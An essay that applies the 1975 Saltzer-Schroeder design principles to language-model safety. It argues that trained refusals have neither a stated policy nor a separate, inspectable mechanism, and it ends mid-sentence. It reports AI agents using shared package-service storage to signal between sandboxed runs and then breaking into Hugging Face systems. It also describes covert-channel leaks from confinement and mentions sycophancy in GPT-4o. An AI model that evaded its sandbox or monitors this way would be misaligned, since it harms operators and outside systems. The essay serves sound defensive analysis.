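# Why Classic Secure-Design Principles Presuppose Specified and Inspectable Mechanisms

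## The 1975 principles and the systems they were written for

Secure-design principles are general rules for building computer systems that let people use only the information and operations they are authorized to use. The best-known list is the eight principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They were written for machines on which someone could specify who may do what, and a mechanism that the people it restrained could not alter could enforce that specification. A large language model, an AI system that writes text and now also operates other software, fits that description poorly. It learns to refuse requests through training, and this behavior is stored in the same numerical parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. How far the principles can guide someone securing such a system depends on what they meant for the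 machines of 1975.

### Shared computers and unequal users

When a computer served one user at a time, its operators could isolate each run and guard it as closely as the data required. Anderson (1972) explained to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that time-sharing ended this arrangement. A time-shared computer switches rapidly among the programs of many people at many terminals, and those programs share the same memory. By the mid-1960s, university researchers had developed such systems far enough for manufacturers to sell them. Program logic replaced controls that people could see and operate by hand, and it became the only thing that kept one user's data separate from another's.

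The system behind the 1975 list was Multics (Multiplexed Information and Computing Service), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric. Serious planning began in 1964, according to Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, and the aim was a prototype "computer utility", a large machine that would serve a community of customers. The designers had reason to worry about security because several users had tried to interfere with the operation of MIT's earlier time-sharing system, according to *Implementation of Security Concepts in a Large-Scale System*. The Multics team treated security as part of the design from the start.

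*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes how Multics expressed an access policy, the rule that fixes which subject may do what to which object. A subject is an active party, such as a user or a running program, and an object is a thing to which the system controls access, such as a file, a device or an account. Every stored segment of data had an access control list of the users who might refer to it. Every running program carried an identifier that it could not forge and that named the person responsible for it, his project and a compartment of his choice. When the program tried to reach a segment, the system compared this identifier with the entries on the list and denied access if none matched. An asterisk matched anything, so the entry "Smith.\*.\* rw" let Smith read and write the segment whatever project he was working on.

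Organizations want this kind of control because the people who share a machine rarely have equal authority. In Saltzer and Schroeder's first example, an airline's reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The airline might well keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Such a system faces three threats: someone may read information without authority, change it without authority, or prevent a legitimate user from using it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's view, the main complication is that the intruder may himself be a legitimate user of the computer.

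They also pointed out that security is a negative requirement. The designer has to prevent *all* unauthorized use, and proving success would mean showing that he had anticipated every threat. Nobody in 1975 had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without flaws, and testers kept finding ways in during penetration exercises. The principles were drawn from experience and served as a substitute for such a method.

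### The eight principles, and two more

Each principle concerns the protection mechanism, meaning the hardware or software that enforces the access policy.

1. Economy of mechanism: keep the design as small and simple as possible. Ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths, so designers find errors only by techniques such as line-by-line inspection, and those work only on something small.
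2. Fail-safe defaults: refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut someone out, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in.
3. Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority. This covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way of identifying the source of each request.
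4. Open design: do not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Only keys and passwords, which are easier to protect, need to stay secret, so any number of reviewers can examine the rest.
5. Separation of privilege: where feasible, make the lock require two keys and give them to different people or programs. No single accident, deception or breach of trust then suffices to open it.
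6. Least privilege: give each program and each user only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and cuts the number of programs that anyone must audit after a misuse.
7. Least common mechanism: minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Every shared part is a possible path for information between users, and it has to satisfy all of them.
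8. Psychological acceptability: make the interface easy enough that people apply the protection correctly as a matter of routine. It should also match the user's own picture of what he wants to protect.

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further principles from the analysis of physical security and warned that they apply only imperfectly to computers. One is the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against someone who must type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Many protection mechanisms cannot be defeated by systematic search, so the attacker waits for a hardware failure or looks for a programming error, and nobody can reliably say how long that will take.

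The other is compromise recording, keeping a dependable record of break-ins where preventing them would cost too much. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, which the owner will notice. A computer break-in usually leaves no such damage, and a clever intruder can erase the evidence.

The list of principles changed before reaching its 1975 form. Saltzer (1973), in a draft of the Multics paper, listed nine principles. The published version of 1974 has five, and in it he acknowledged that the team had formulated them during the project, not in advance. The 1975 list has eight. The Multics designers also knowingly broke one of their own rules, that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. They let an access control list exclude one named member of a project while admitting the rest,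 because listing every other member by name would have been clumsy. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably not have objected, since they offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should either account for or confirm to be unimportant. An argument that a system violates a principle must therefore also show what goes wrong as a result.

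Designers have since followed some of the principles more closely than others. Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, found that most of them had entered the US Defense Department's standard for computer security and that least privilege, open design and separation of privilege were still widely recognized. The two doubtful additions had done better than expected in 1975, since designers routinely calculate work factors for cryptographic keys and every secure system keeps event logs. But he judged that simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central part. Vendors sell improvements that add complexity, and an email passes through a packet filter, a virus scanner and a spam filter on its way to a mailbox, none of which makes the whole decision. Conventional software therefore already falls well short of the 1975 ideal, and a fair comparison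 with language models has to account for that.

### A wall, a door and a guard

In the simple model of protection behind the list, Saltzer and Schroeder divide the information in a computer into separate collections. Each collection gets uniform protection, just as anyone with the combination to a vault can take any of the diamonds inside. The designer builds an impenetrable wall around each collection, with a door and a guard. The guard must be able to tell who has authority to enter, and each visitor must be able to identify himself reliably, so the guard usually demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses.

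Their first worked example shows this in hardware. One computer has to serve several users who share nothing, and each should be able to work as though he had a slower machine to himself. The programs all sit in one memory, whose locations have numbers called addresses. Without protection, any program could read or overwrite another by using that program's addresses.

The designer therefore adds a descriptor register, a small hardware store that holds two numbers. The base is the lowest address that the running program may use, and the bound is the number of locations beyond the base that it may also use. Extra hardware sits in the path between processor and memory and checks every reference. It lets a reference to address *a* through only if

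base ≤ *a* ≤ base + bound.

Suppose the base is 40,000 and the bound 10,000. The program can read and write freely at addresses 40,000 through 49,999. If it tries to read address 62,000, where someone else's program lies, the hardware blocks the attempt. This check doesn't depend on the purpose of the program or of the read.

This protection fails if a program can change its own base and bound, because it could load 0 as the base and the size of the whole memory as the bound, and so gain access to all of memory. The designer therefore adds a privileged state bit to the processor, and the hardware allows the descriptor register to be loaded only when that bit is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. It chooses which user runs next, loads that user's base and bound, turns the bit off and hands over the processor.

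The bit then needs protection too. User programs must be able to turn it on to call the supervisor, but a program that could turn it on and carry on running would have become a supervisor itself. The solution is a single instruction that turns the bit on and transfers control to the supervisor at an entry point the designer has planned. The user program can start privileged execution, but the instructions that then run are the supervisor's. Saltzer and Schroeder count three protection mechanisms here, for the programs in memory, the descriptor register and the bit, and each has a wall, a door and a guard.

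The supervisor keeps every user's base and bound in a table. If a user program could alter the table, it could give itself any part of memory the next time its turn came. Preventing this takes no extra device, because the table lies in the supervisor's own part of memory, outside the range of every user program. The hardware that separates users from one another therefore also protects the supervisor from all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder cite this as an example of economy of mechanism, and they say that using protection mechanisms to protect their own implementation is a common strategy and an occasional source of confusion.

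That leaves the supervisor, which may mistakenly give a user the wrong base and bound, or start a user's program with the bit on. The hardware will then enforce those wrong settings.

### Anderson's reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Three years before the tutorial appeared, the Air Force had been facing the same dependence on a correct supervisor. To let people with different security clearances share one computer, it usually cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine, which was expensive and removed the insider threat only by definition. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel that looked for a better solution. E. L. Glaser, whom Saltzer and Schroeder credit with suggesting fail-safe defaults in 1965, chaired the panel. The report's main concern was the "malicious user", who already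 has legitimate access to the system and can write programs to run on it, so barriers around the building do not stop him.

The panel's answer starts from a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object: read it, write it, execute it, or nothing. (A subject can also appear among the columns, since one program may have the power to stop another.) A reference monitor is a protection mechanism that compares every attempted access with this table and lets through only what the table allows. Anderson attached three requirements to it:

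- It must be tamperproof. If anyone can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to analyze.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

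In the second volume Anderson put the last requirement more strongly: the mechanism must be capable of being proved correct.

Anderson tried the requirements on a machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register of the kind in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, and it kept each user's program inside its own memory. But a program that wanted to read or print something had to call the supervisor, and most of GCOS III ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself was counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Anderson thought the record of successful penetrations was enough to show that the system was not safe from tampering. The bounds register worked, but the large privileged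 program that every user had to call was still a weakness. Anderson doubted that designers could add security to such a system later if they had not built it in from the beginning.

The three requirements assume that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that the communication lines are safe, and that the hardware works.

The trusted computing base of a system is all the parts whose failure could break its security. In the example of the isolated users, it consists of the address check, the privileged state bit, the supervisor and the hardware that carries them out. The users' programs are outside it because even a faulty or hostile one cannot harm other users. "Trusted" means only that security depends on the part, whether or not the part is trustworthy.

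A well-designed trusted computing base consists of a reference monitor and little else. In a system like GCOS III, the trusted computing base includes most of the operating system, and the more code it contains, the harder it is to believe that all of it is correct. Its boundary also depends on which access policy is being enforced. A web server that keeps customers out of one another's accounts may be an ordinary, untrusted program under the operating system's policy, but it is part of the trusted computing base for the policy that protects those accounts.

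### Weights and training

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation made up mostly of multiplications and additions. Its input is text in the form of numbers, and its output is a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. Software around the model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building an answer one fragment at a time. Developers can also connect the model to other programs so that the generated text can open a file or send a message. The model is then a subject in Anderson's sense.

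The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by in its calculations, often many billions of them, and they determine how it behaves. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic and the code that trains the network, but not the weights. These start as random values, and pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, makes them useful. The training program runs the network on a passage from a huge collection of text, measures how much probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After a vast number of these steps the network predicts text well, which requires it to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. It will also continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one.

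Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or have people or other models score its answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is the part meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It ordinarily adjusts the same weights that already encode the model's knowledge and skills, without adding a separate component.

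Training data can include only a tiny share of the inputs a model will receive in use. Generalization is how the trained model behaves on the rest. For example, a developer may have trained a model on thousands of refusals to explain how to make a poison, nearly all in plain English. How the model responds to the same request in Zulu or inside a computer program depends on how its training generalizes, and the developer has to test it to find out.

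## The assumptions of a stated policy and a separate mechanism

The argument against relying on the 1975 principles for a model trained in this way has four steps:

1. The principles give protection only where someone has stated an access policy.
2. They also need a protection mechanism that the subjects cannot alter and that reviewers can inspect.
3. Safety behavior that developers train into a model has neither a stated policy nor a mechanism of this kind.
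4. So the principles give no assurance for safety that rests on that behavior.

Assurance is justified confidence that a mechanism meets its specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. A trained model might refuse every harmful request that anyone ever sends it, but nobody could establish this in advance by the means that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. This conclusion does not cover safety that comes from outside the model, such as a lock that keeps the model from opening a file. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to show either that trained behavior meets both assumptions, a stated policy and a separate mechanism, or that the principles can do without the one it fails to meet.

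### What the two assumptions require

An access policy is a function. If *S* is the set of subjects, *O* the set of objects and *A* the set of actions, the policy is

*P* : *S* × *O* × *A* → {allow, deny}.

For any subject, object and action, *P* returns one of two answers. The table in Anderson's report is one way of writing such a function. In the airline example, *P*(reservation agent, passenger list, print) = deny. An airline with 200 employees, 1,000 files and 3 possible actions has 600,000 combinations. Instead of writing out every answer, the airline writes a short list of permissions and adds that the system denies everything else.

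The answer may also depend on circumstances. An owner may want a file to be open only on weekdays between nine and four, or want changes to go through only if two users agree. Saltzer and Schroeder described the protected subsystem for such cases. It is a set of programs with sole access to certain data, which other programs can call only at fixed entry points. Their example is an instructor's grade book. A student may read his own grades and the class distribution, and an assistant may enter a new grade but not change it later without the instructor's approval. A protected subsystem can enforce any restriction that someone can specify as an algorithm. The first assumption therefore allows *P* to take the time of day or the history of earlier requests as further inputs, however complicated it becomes, provided that it gives a definite answer.

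A stated policy must exist apart from the mechanism that applies it. Without this condition, every language model would trivially meet the assumption, because a trained network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and someone could call that function the policy. The model could then never violate its policy. If someone asked in Zulu how to make a poison and the model explained, the explanation would count as permitted, because there would be no separate rule by which to call it a mistake.

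Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that certifying a system first requires a precise model of its protection goals, against which people can measure the design and the implementation. They admitted that such a model was hard to produce. Complete isolation of users was easy to model, but controlled sharing raised many unsuspected policy questions, and even the well-documented military rules led to surprisingly complex formulations. The systems of 1975 therefore met the assumption of a stated policy only in part.

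The second assumption concerns a monitor *M* that receives every attempted access and lets it through only if *M*(*s*, *o*, *a*) = allow. The monitor is correct if it agrees with *P* on every combination. It is separate if no subject it restrains can write to it or to the records it reads. The policy can include that condition as *P*(*s*, *M*, write) = deny for every restrained subject *s*. The supervisor's table in the example of the isolated users had this protection.

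This condition is harder to check than it looks. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X in any way. To answer, one must check whether his name is on the file's access list, whether he may change that list, whether he may change the record of who may change it, and so on. If he may change the list or any of these records, he can in effect write to the monitor.

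*Naval Postgraduate School Center for INFOSEC Studies and Research* (Irvine, 1997), which describes a US Navy curriculum in computer security, restates Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small as a requirement that people be able to inspect it and judge whether it works. Irvine also gives an example of a good mechanism in a bad position. A bank gives its customers a tamperproof smart card that encrypts whatever they send. One customer downloads a multimedia package containing hidden code, which exploits a flaw in the operating system and replaces the software that handles banking requests. The new software never calls the card and passes the customer's details to the modem unencrypted. Irvine's remedy is to leave the card as it is and rearrange the machine so that everything the modem sends to the bank must first go through the card.

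### How far each principle depends on them

Saltzer and Schroeder did not list these assumptions as such. The evidence for them lies in the reasons they gave for each principle.

Economy of mechanism assumes both a stated policy and a separate mechanism. It is meant to help people find unwanted access paths, and a path is unwanted only in relation to a rule about who should have access. To inspect a system line by line, people must also be able to understand the lines and know which ones to read. In most operating systems of the day, the code that enforced protection was "thoroughly tangled" with a much larger body of other code, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought this made certification impossibly complex. They also rejected testing sample cases as a substitute for inspection, saying that it gives almost no information because a protection rule mostly concerns what must not happen.

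Fail-safe defaults depend mainly on the stated policy. Someone has to list the permissions before a system can refuse whatever is not on the list. The claimed advantage of these defaults, that mistakes are noticed quickly, also depends on people knowing what the policy entitles them to. A boarding agent who cannot print his passenger list complains because he knows he should be able to.

Complete mediation requires a rule to check each request against and a place through which every request passes. To save time, designers often let a system remember the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism about such proposals because the requester's authority may have changed since the check, in which case the system must update the remembered result. This advice makes sense only if an authoritative record of who may do what exists separately from the remembered results.

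Open design depends on inspection by outside reviewers or by skeptical users checking that the system is adequate for their purpose. A developer who publishes a model's weights has followed the wording of this principle, but reviewers benefit only as far as they can tell from the weights what the model will do. Separation of privilege requires less of the policy, which only has to specify who holds the two keys. But it requires a lock that neither holder can alter, since a holder who could alter the lock would not need the other key.

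In their principle of psychological acceptability, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user will make errors if he has to translate his idea of what needs protecting into a "radically different specification language". They assumed he would write a specification. A language model's user can instead say what he wants in ordinary English, but without a specification, nobody has a definite rule against which to check the model's interpretation of his words.

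Least privilege and least common mechanism depend least on the two assumptions. Taking a privilege away from a program limits the harm it can do by mistake, even if nobody can predict the mistake or read the program's code. A company that gives a model no access to its email does not need to know how the model would decide what to send. Something must still withhold the access, and someone must judge which privileges the job requires, but even a rough judgment helps. Reducing the machinery that users share helps in the same way, whatever their programs contain. Saltzer and Schroeder advised putting a new function in a library rather than the supervisor when either was possible, so that a user who distrusted the function could replace it or do without it.

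Compromise recording, one of the two principles Saltzer and Schroeder added with reservations, doesn't need a policy fixed in advance. An investigator can read the record afterward and then decide whether what happened was acceptable. But the program being recorded must not be able to tamper with the record.

The text therefore supports the need for a separate mechanism in most of the eight principles. It supports the need for a stated policy most strongly in economy of mechanism, fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. Later teaching has kept both ideas. For example, the textbook chapter *Design Principles* introduces the eight as principles for building "mechanisms for supporting security policies".

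### Evidence on the other side

Other passages in the 1975 paper count against a strict reading of the two assumptions. For instance, if the principles are warnings, the claim that they protect *only* under certain conditions looks too strong. But a violation still calls for a review. Someone can at least attempt to review an oversized supervisor, while it is much less clear how anyone would review behavior stored in billions of weights. Treating the principles as warnings therefore does not make them much easier to apply to a trained model.

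Saltzer and Schroeder also expected some legitimate users to be hostile. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) explains that designers first put protection mechanisms into computers to stop "one user's malice or error" from harming other users. Since these mechanisms were created to deal with unreliable and hostile subjects, the principles do not fail for language models just because such models are unreliable or might turn against their operators.

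Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to make some decisions instead of an algorithm. Before information moved from a highly protected file to a less protected one, a person was to judge that it was not sensitive. They also described a "prescript", an instruction attached to an access list that takes effect when someone with the authority to change the list tries to do so. The system might record the person's name, wait a day, wait until a second person requests the same change, or wait for a signal from a designated official, much as the police need a warrant to search a house. None of these steps determines whether the change is justified. The first assumption therefore needs a small correction. A stated policy may leave a decision to someone's judgment, as long as it specifies when that judgment is required and who makes it.

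### Borrowed programs and confinement

The most serious counter-evidence concerns programs written by outsiders. Suppose a company obtains a fast sorting program from a contract software house. The program has to read the company's data to sort it, and it could make an illicit copy. Only a complete audit would rule this out, and Saltzer and Schroeder did not ask for one. They thought that having to write or thoroughly audit every program it used would be an unbearable economic burden for most organizations. Saltzer and Schroeder instead recommended confinement, which means running the borrowed program so that it can use the data but cannot pass it on.

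One way to do this uses labels. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of compartments in which a running program is working, and *L*(*o*) the set of compartments marked on a file. The system then applies two rules:

- the program may read the file only if *L*(*o*) ⊆ *L*(*s*), that is, if the program has every label that the file has;
- the program may write to the file only if *L*(*o*) = *L*(*s*).

Suppose the program is working in the compartments "pricing policy" and "new product line". It may read a file marked with either label or both, but it may write only to files marked with both. Without the restriction on writing, it could copy details of the new product into a file marked only "pricing policy", where people outside the product team could read them. Both checks compare only sets of labels, so they do not depend on the program's purpose, author or internal workings.

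The term "confinement" comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson wanted to confine an *arbitrary* program, promising only that it could not leak its user's data, not that it would still work. He stressed that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough, but this is impractical because programs need the supervisor for ordinary tasks such as reading a file. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call programs that were either confined or trusted. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the user has to trust it.

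On this view, people need to be able to inspect only the mechanism, not the subject. An operator can run a model whose weights nobody understands behind a mechanism that people do understand, just as the company runs the sorting program. Security researchers from Google, several American universities and other companies defend this position in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They want developers to treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and to enforce the rules outside it. In their view, a well-behaved model can reduce how much the other defenses have to do, but security must not depend on its behavior alone.

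Borrowed programs therefore show that the 1975 principles can still be useful when a system contains parts that nobody can read, though people sometimes claim otherwise. They do not refute the conclusion about trained safety behavior, because a company that confines the sorting program relies on the labels and the supervisor for safety and does not assume that the program is trustworthy.

### The limits of confinement

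Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that confinement could ever be complete on a shared machine. A confined program could vary how often it fetches data from storage, and someone outside could observe the changes. It could also stop running. Its user might then ask the program's author for help, and the author would learn that it had stopped, which could itself be a signal.

Lampson listed further leaks. If the program's owner charges for its use, he receives a copy of the bill, and the amounts can carry a few bits of information even when the form of the bill is restricted. Many systems prevent one program from opening a file for writing while another is reading it. A confined program can therefore signal to an accomplice by holding a file open or closing it, and the accomplice can read the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep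 the programs in step, they can pass a continuous stream of bits. A program's effect on the speed of the whole machine gives a noisier signal, but with suitable coding a message will get through as long as the effect isn't zero.

Lampson still thought someone could write a trustworthy supervisor, since the number of leaks is finite and a designer can block each one he identifies. He doubted there was any rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for a limit on its rate.

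*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how AI agents exploited a leak of this kind in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but gave them a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents used the service's storage to communicate between runs, and they got the service to make internet requests for them. They then broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Shared storage was the first of Lampson's categories of leak. He considered it fairly straightforward to block, and thought the main difficulty was finding every kind of storage a system provides.

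Better engineering might close such gaps, but it cannot remove another limit of confinement, which stops a program only from sending data to anyone except its caller. Lampson distinguished this from the danger that a program "may not perform as advertised", for which he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He worried less about this danger because a dissatisfied customer could use the incorrect output as evidence to claim compensation. That remedy doesn't help when someone asks a language model how to make a poison and receives a good answer. The caller is satisfied, the victim is someone else, and the model has delivered the harmful text through the one channel that confinement must keep open. Preventing this requires judging the content of the answer, and developers commonly use safety training to get the model to do so itself.

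### Four combinations of rule and mechanism

Trained safety behavior does not meet the assumption of a stated policy because developers convey what they want largely through examples and scores. They may also write guidelines, but these use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that formal policy languages cannot express such terms. The assumption of a separate mechanism also fails because safety training adds no distinct component that could be isolated from the rest of the model.

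Saltzer and Schroeder noted that in some applications an externally administered code of ethics, which relies on people's own restraint, may protect information well enough that the computer needs no special provisions. They set such cases aside because their paper was about mechanisms inside the computer. Trained refusals resemble the code of ethics more than the guard at the door, and organizations that depend on people's restraint have other ways of supporting it.

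A system can also meet the assumption of a stated policy but not that of a separate mechanism. GCOS III, the operating system that Anderson criticized, had explicit access rules written into its code. But when the supervisor worked on behalf of a user's program, it was, in his words, "in effect an extension of that user". With the bounds check off, nothing separated the rules from the program they were meant to restrain.

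A guard model, a second language model that allows or blocks each action the first one proposes, has the opposite weakness. It is separate in the sense defined above, because its operator can keep its weights where the first model cannot write to them, but its rule is learned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such guards as "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". No formal specification lists which actions a guard should allow after which sequence of events, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently. An attacker who cannot alter the guard may still find wording that misleads it.

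| | Mechanism separate from the subject | Mechanism inside the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule stated** | The base-and-bound check, which compares each address with two numbers that user programs cannot change | The GCOS III supervisor, which had written rules but acted as an extension of the user's program |
| **Rule learned** | A guard model, which judges another model's proposed actions and whose weights that model cannot alter | Refusals that safety training has put into a model's own weights |

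## Stated policies and behavior learned from examples

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, give a small example of a stated policy. Two running programs, Sam and Joe, share a computer. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then gives Joe the right to execute the first and read the second. The access matrix afterward looks like this:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
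|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | – | – | own | own |
| **Joe** | – | – | execute | read |

If Joe tries to write to Data, the protection mechanism refuses because Joe's cell for that file contains only "read". Sam owns Data but cannot read it yet, though he may add that right at any time. Anyone who consults the table will find the same permissions.

### How a model acquires a rule

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer a clinic's email and keep diagnoses private. The developer can train it on sample conversations in which the assistant refuses to give a stranger information about a patient, and on ratings of the model's own answers.

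Neither method puts the rule itself into the model. A thousand examples of refusing to tell strangers a diagnosis fit both the rule "never disclose a diagnosis" and the rule "disclose a diagnosis only to the patient and their care team". These rules conflict when the patient's surgeon asks for the diagnosis, and the training may not have settled which one the model follows. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

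Some developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Developers can turn such a document into training data, for example by having a model grade answers against the document's principles. The text then affects the weights only through those examples and grades. According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, some specifications shape training directly, while others only record an intention that guides the company's decisions about what to train. The model may not have the text available when it answers a user.

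The grades used in training can also conflict with the written policy. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o readier to flatter its users and agree with them, contrary to the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *SpecEval*).

### Why a model specification is not an access policy

An access policy has to return "allow" or "deny" for every request. A few rules in these documents come close to that. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a company that has set up an OpenAI model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else. A user asks it for three. Under the Model Spec, instructions from a higher authority prevail, and the company outranks the user, so the model should write one haiku. Anyone can check whether it complied by counting the haikus.

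Rules about harm or sensitive information are different because their terms don't apply to a fixed set of things. A computer can list every file marked *pricing policy*, but nobody can list everything that counts as sensitive information. A home address, for example, is harmless on a parcel label but dangerous in a message to a stalker. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that even correctness and usefulness have no algorithmic definition for a general-purpose model. A model asked "what is my next meeting?" could reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

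Developers have deliberately accepted some of this openness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objects that Anthropic lets the model decide how to balance competing principles, and so does not specify the intended behavior when values conflict. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* compares the constitution to a letter in which Anthropic tries to pass on wisdom and advice. Such a letter, if good, may produce better conduct than a table of rules would, but it doesn't specify which of two defensible answers the writer would consider a violation.

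### How closely models follow their published rules

In OpenAI's own test, Guo and Wolfe used 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were everyday exchanges without tricks. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they did not weight the cases by importance or frequency.

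The full Model Spec was in theory enough for the grader to work from, but the grader was more accurate when it also had a short note, checked by a person, on what compliance meant in that particular conversation. This matters more here than the percentages because it means someone had to decide the case before the grader could apply the rule to it reliably.

Ahmed and colleagues set a minimum standard that a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification when another copy of that model is the judge. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's specification, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google system, and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each, for a total of 2,360. Anthropic's models met the standard 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't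 measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The Google figure is especially hard to interpret because, as Chan notes, nobody outside the company knows whether Sparrow's rules still apply to its models.

Most models did badly on one OpenAI statement about preventing imminent harm, which requires the assistant to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice in a dangerous situation. Some models instead explained how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life, and the judges marked them as noncompliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the statement was badly worded and that the judges had followed its wording over its purpose. A low score can therefore result from a faulty rule rather than a faulty model.

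Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each of the firmest rules, those with words such as "must" or "shall", with four prompts ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's firm rules on none of 88 prompts and a Claude Sonnet model on 3 of 87, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's on 58 of 160, or 36%. Because GPT-4o was sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec they used, they also tested GPT-5.5, which came out after that version. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-5.5 still broke 32% of the firm rules, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

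Those rates are probably too high, because the method that extracted rules from the documents tended to drop their qualifications. They also depend on which model grades the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had three models from different companies grade a sample of the same answers, GPT-4o's violation rate on OpenAI's firm rules came out at 22.5%, 35% and 42.5%. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. The evidence is therefore good enough to rank models by how closely they follow a document, but it is poor support for estimates of how often a model breaks its rules.

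### Where the rules conflict or run out

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases where a specification gives no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a catalog of 3,307 values that Claude models express, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each pair, they had models write requests for which no answer could satisfy both values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the board that promises a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats.

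Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly for it. They measured disagreement on each request by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger result. If six answers score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

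They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, reasoning that models trained toward the same document should disagree most where it is unclear. On randomly chosen requests, all five answers failed the check 1.1% of the time. On requests where the models disagreed strongly, all five failed 5.1% of the time. Some of these failures came from conflicting clauses. Under the Model Spec, a model should assume the best intentions but also restrict dangerous information. When a request has both a research use and a harmful one, refusing breaks the first rule and answering may break the second.

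In other cases the specification's rules were incomplete. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun out of household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The graders passed them all, and nothing in the specification favored the more helpful refusals.

The graders themselves supply the most direct evidence on whether the Model Spec works as a policy. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full document and judged the same 5,000 answers. On average, two graders agreed 72% of the time. Given how often each of them flagged an answer, they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

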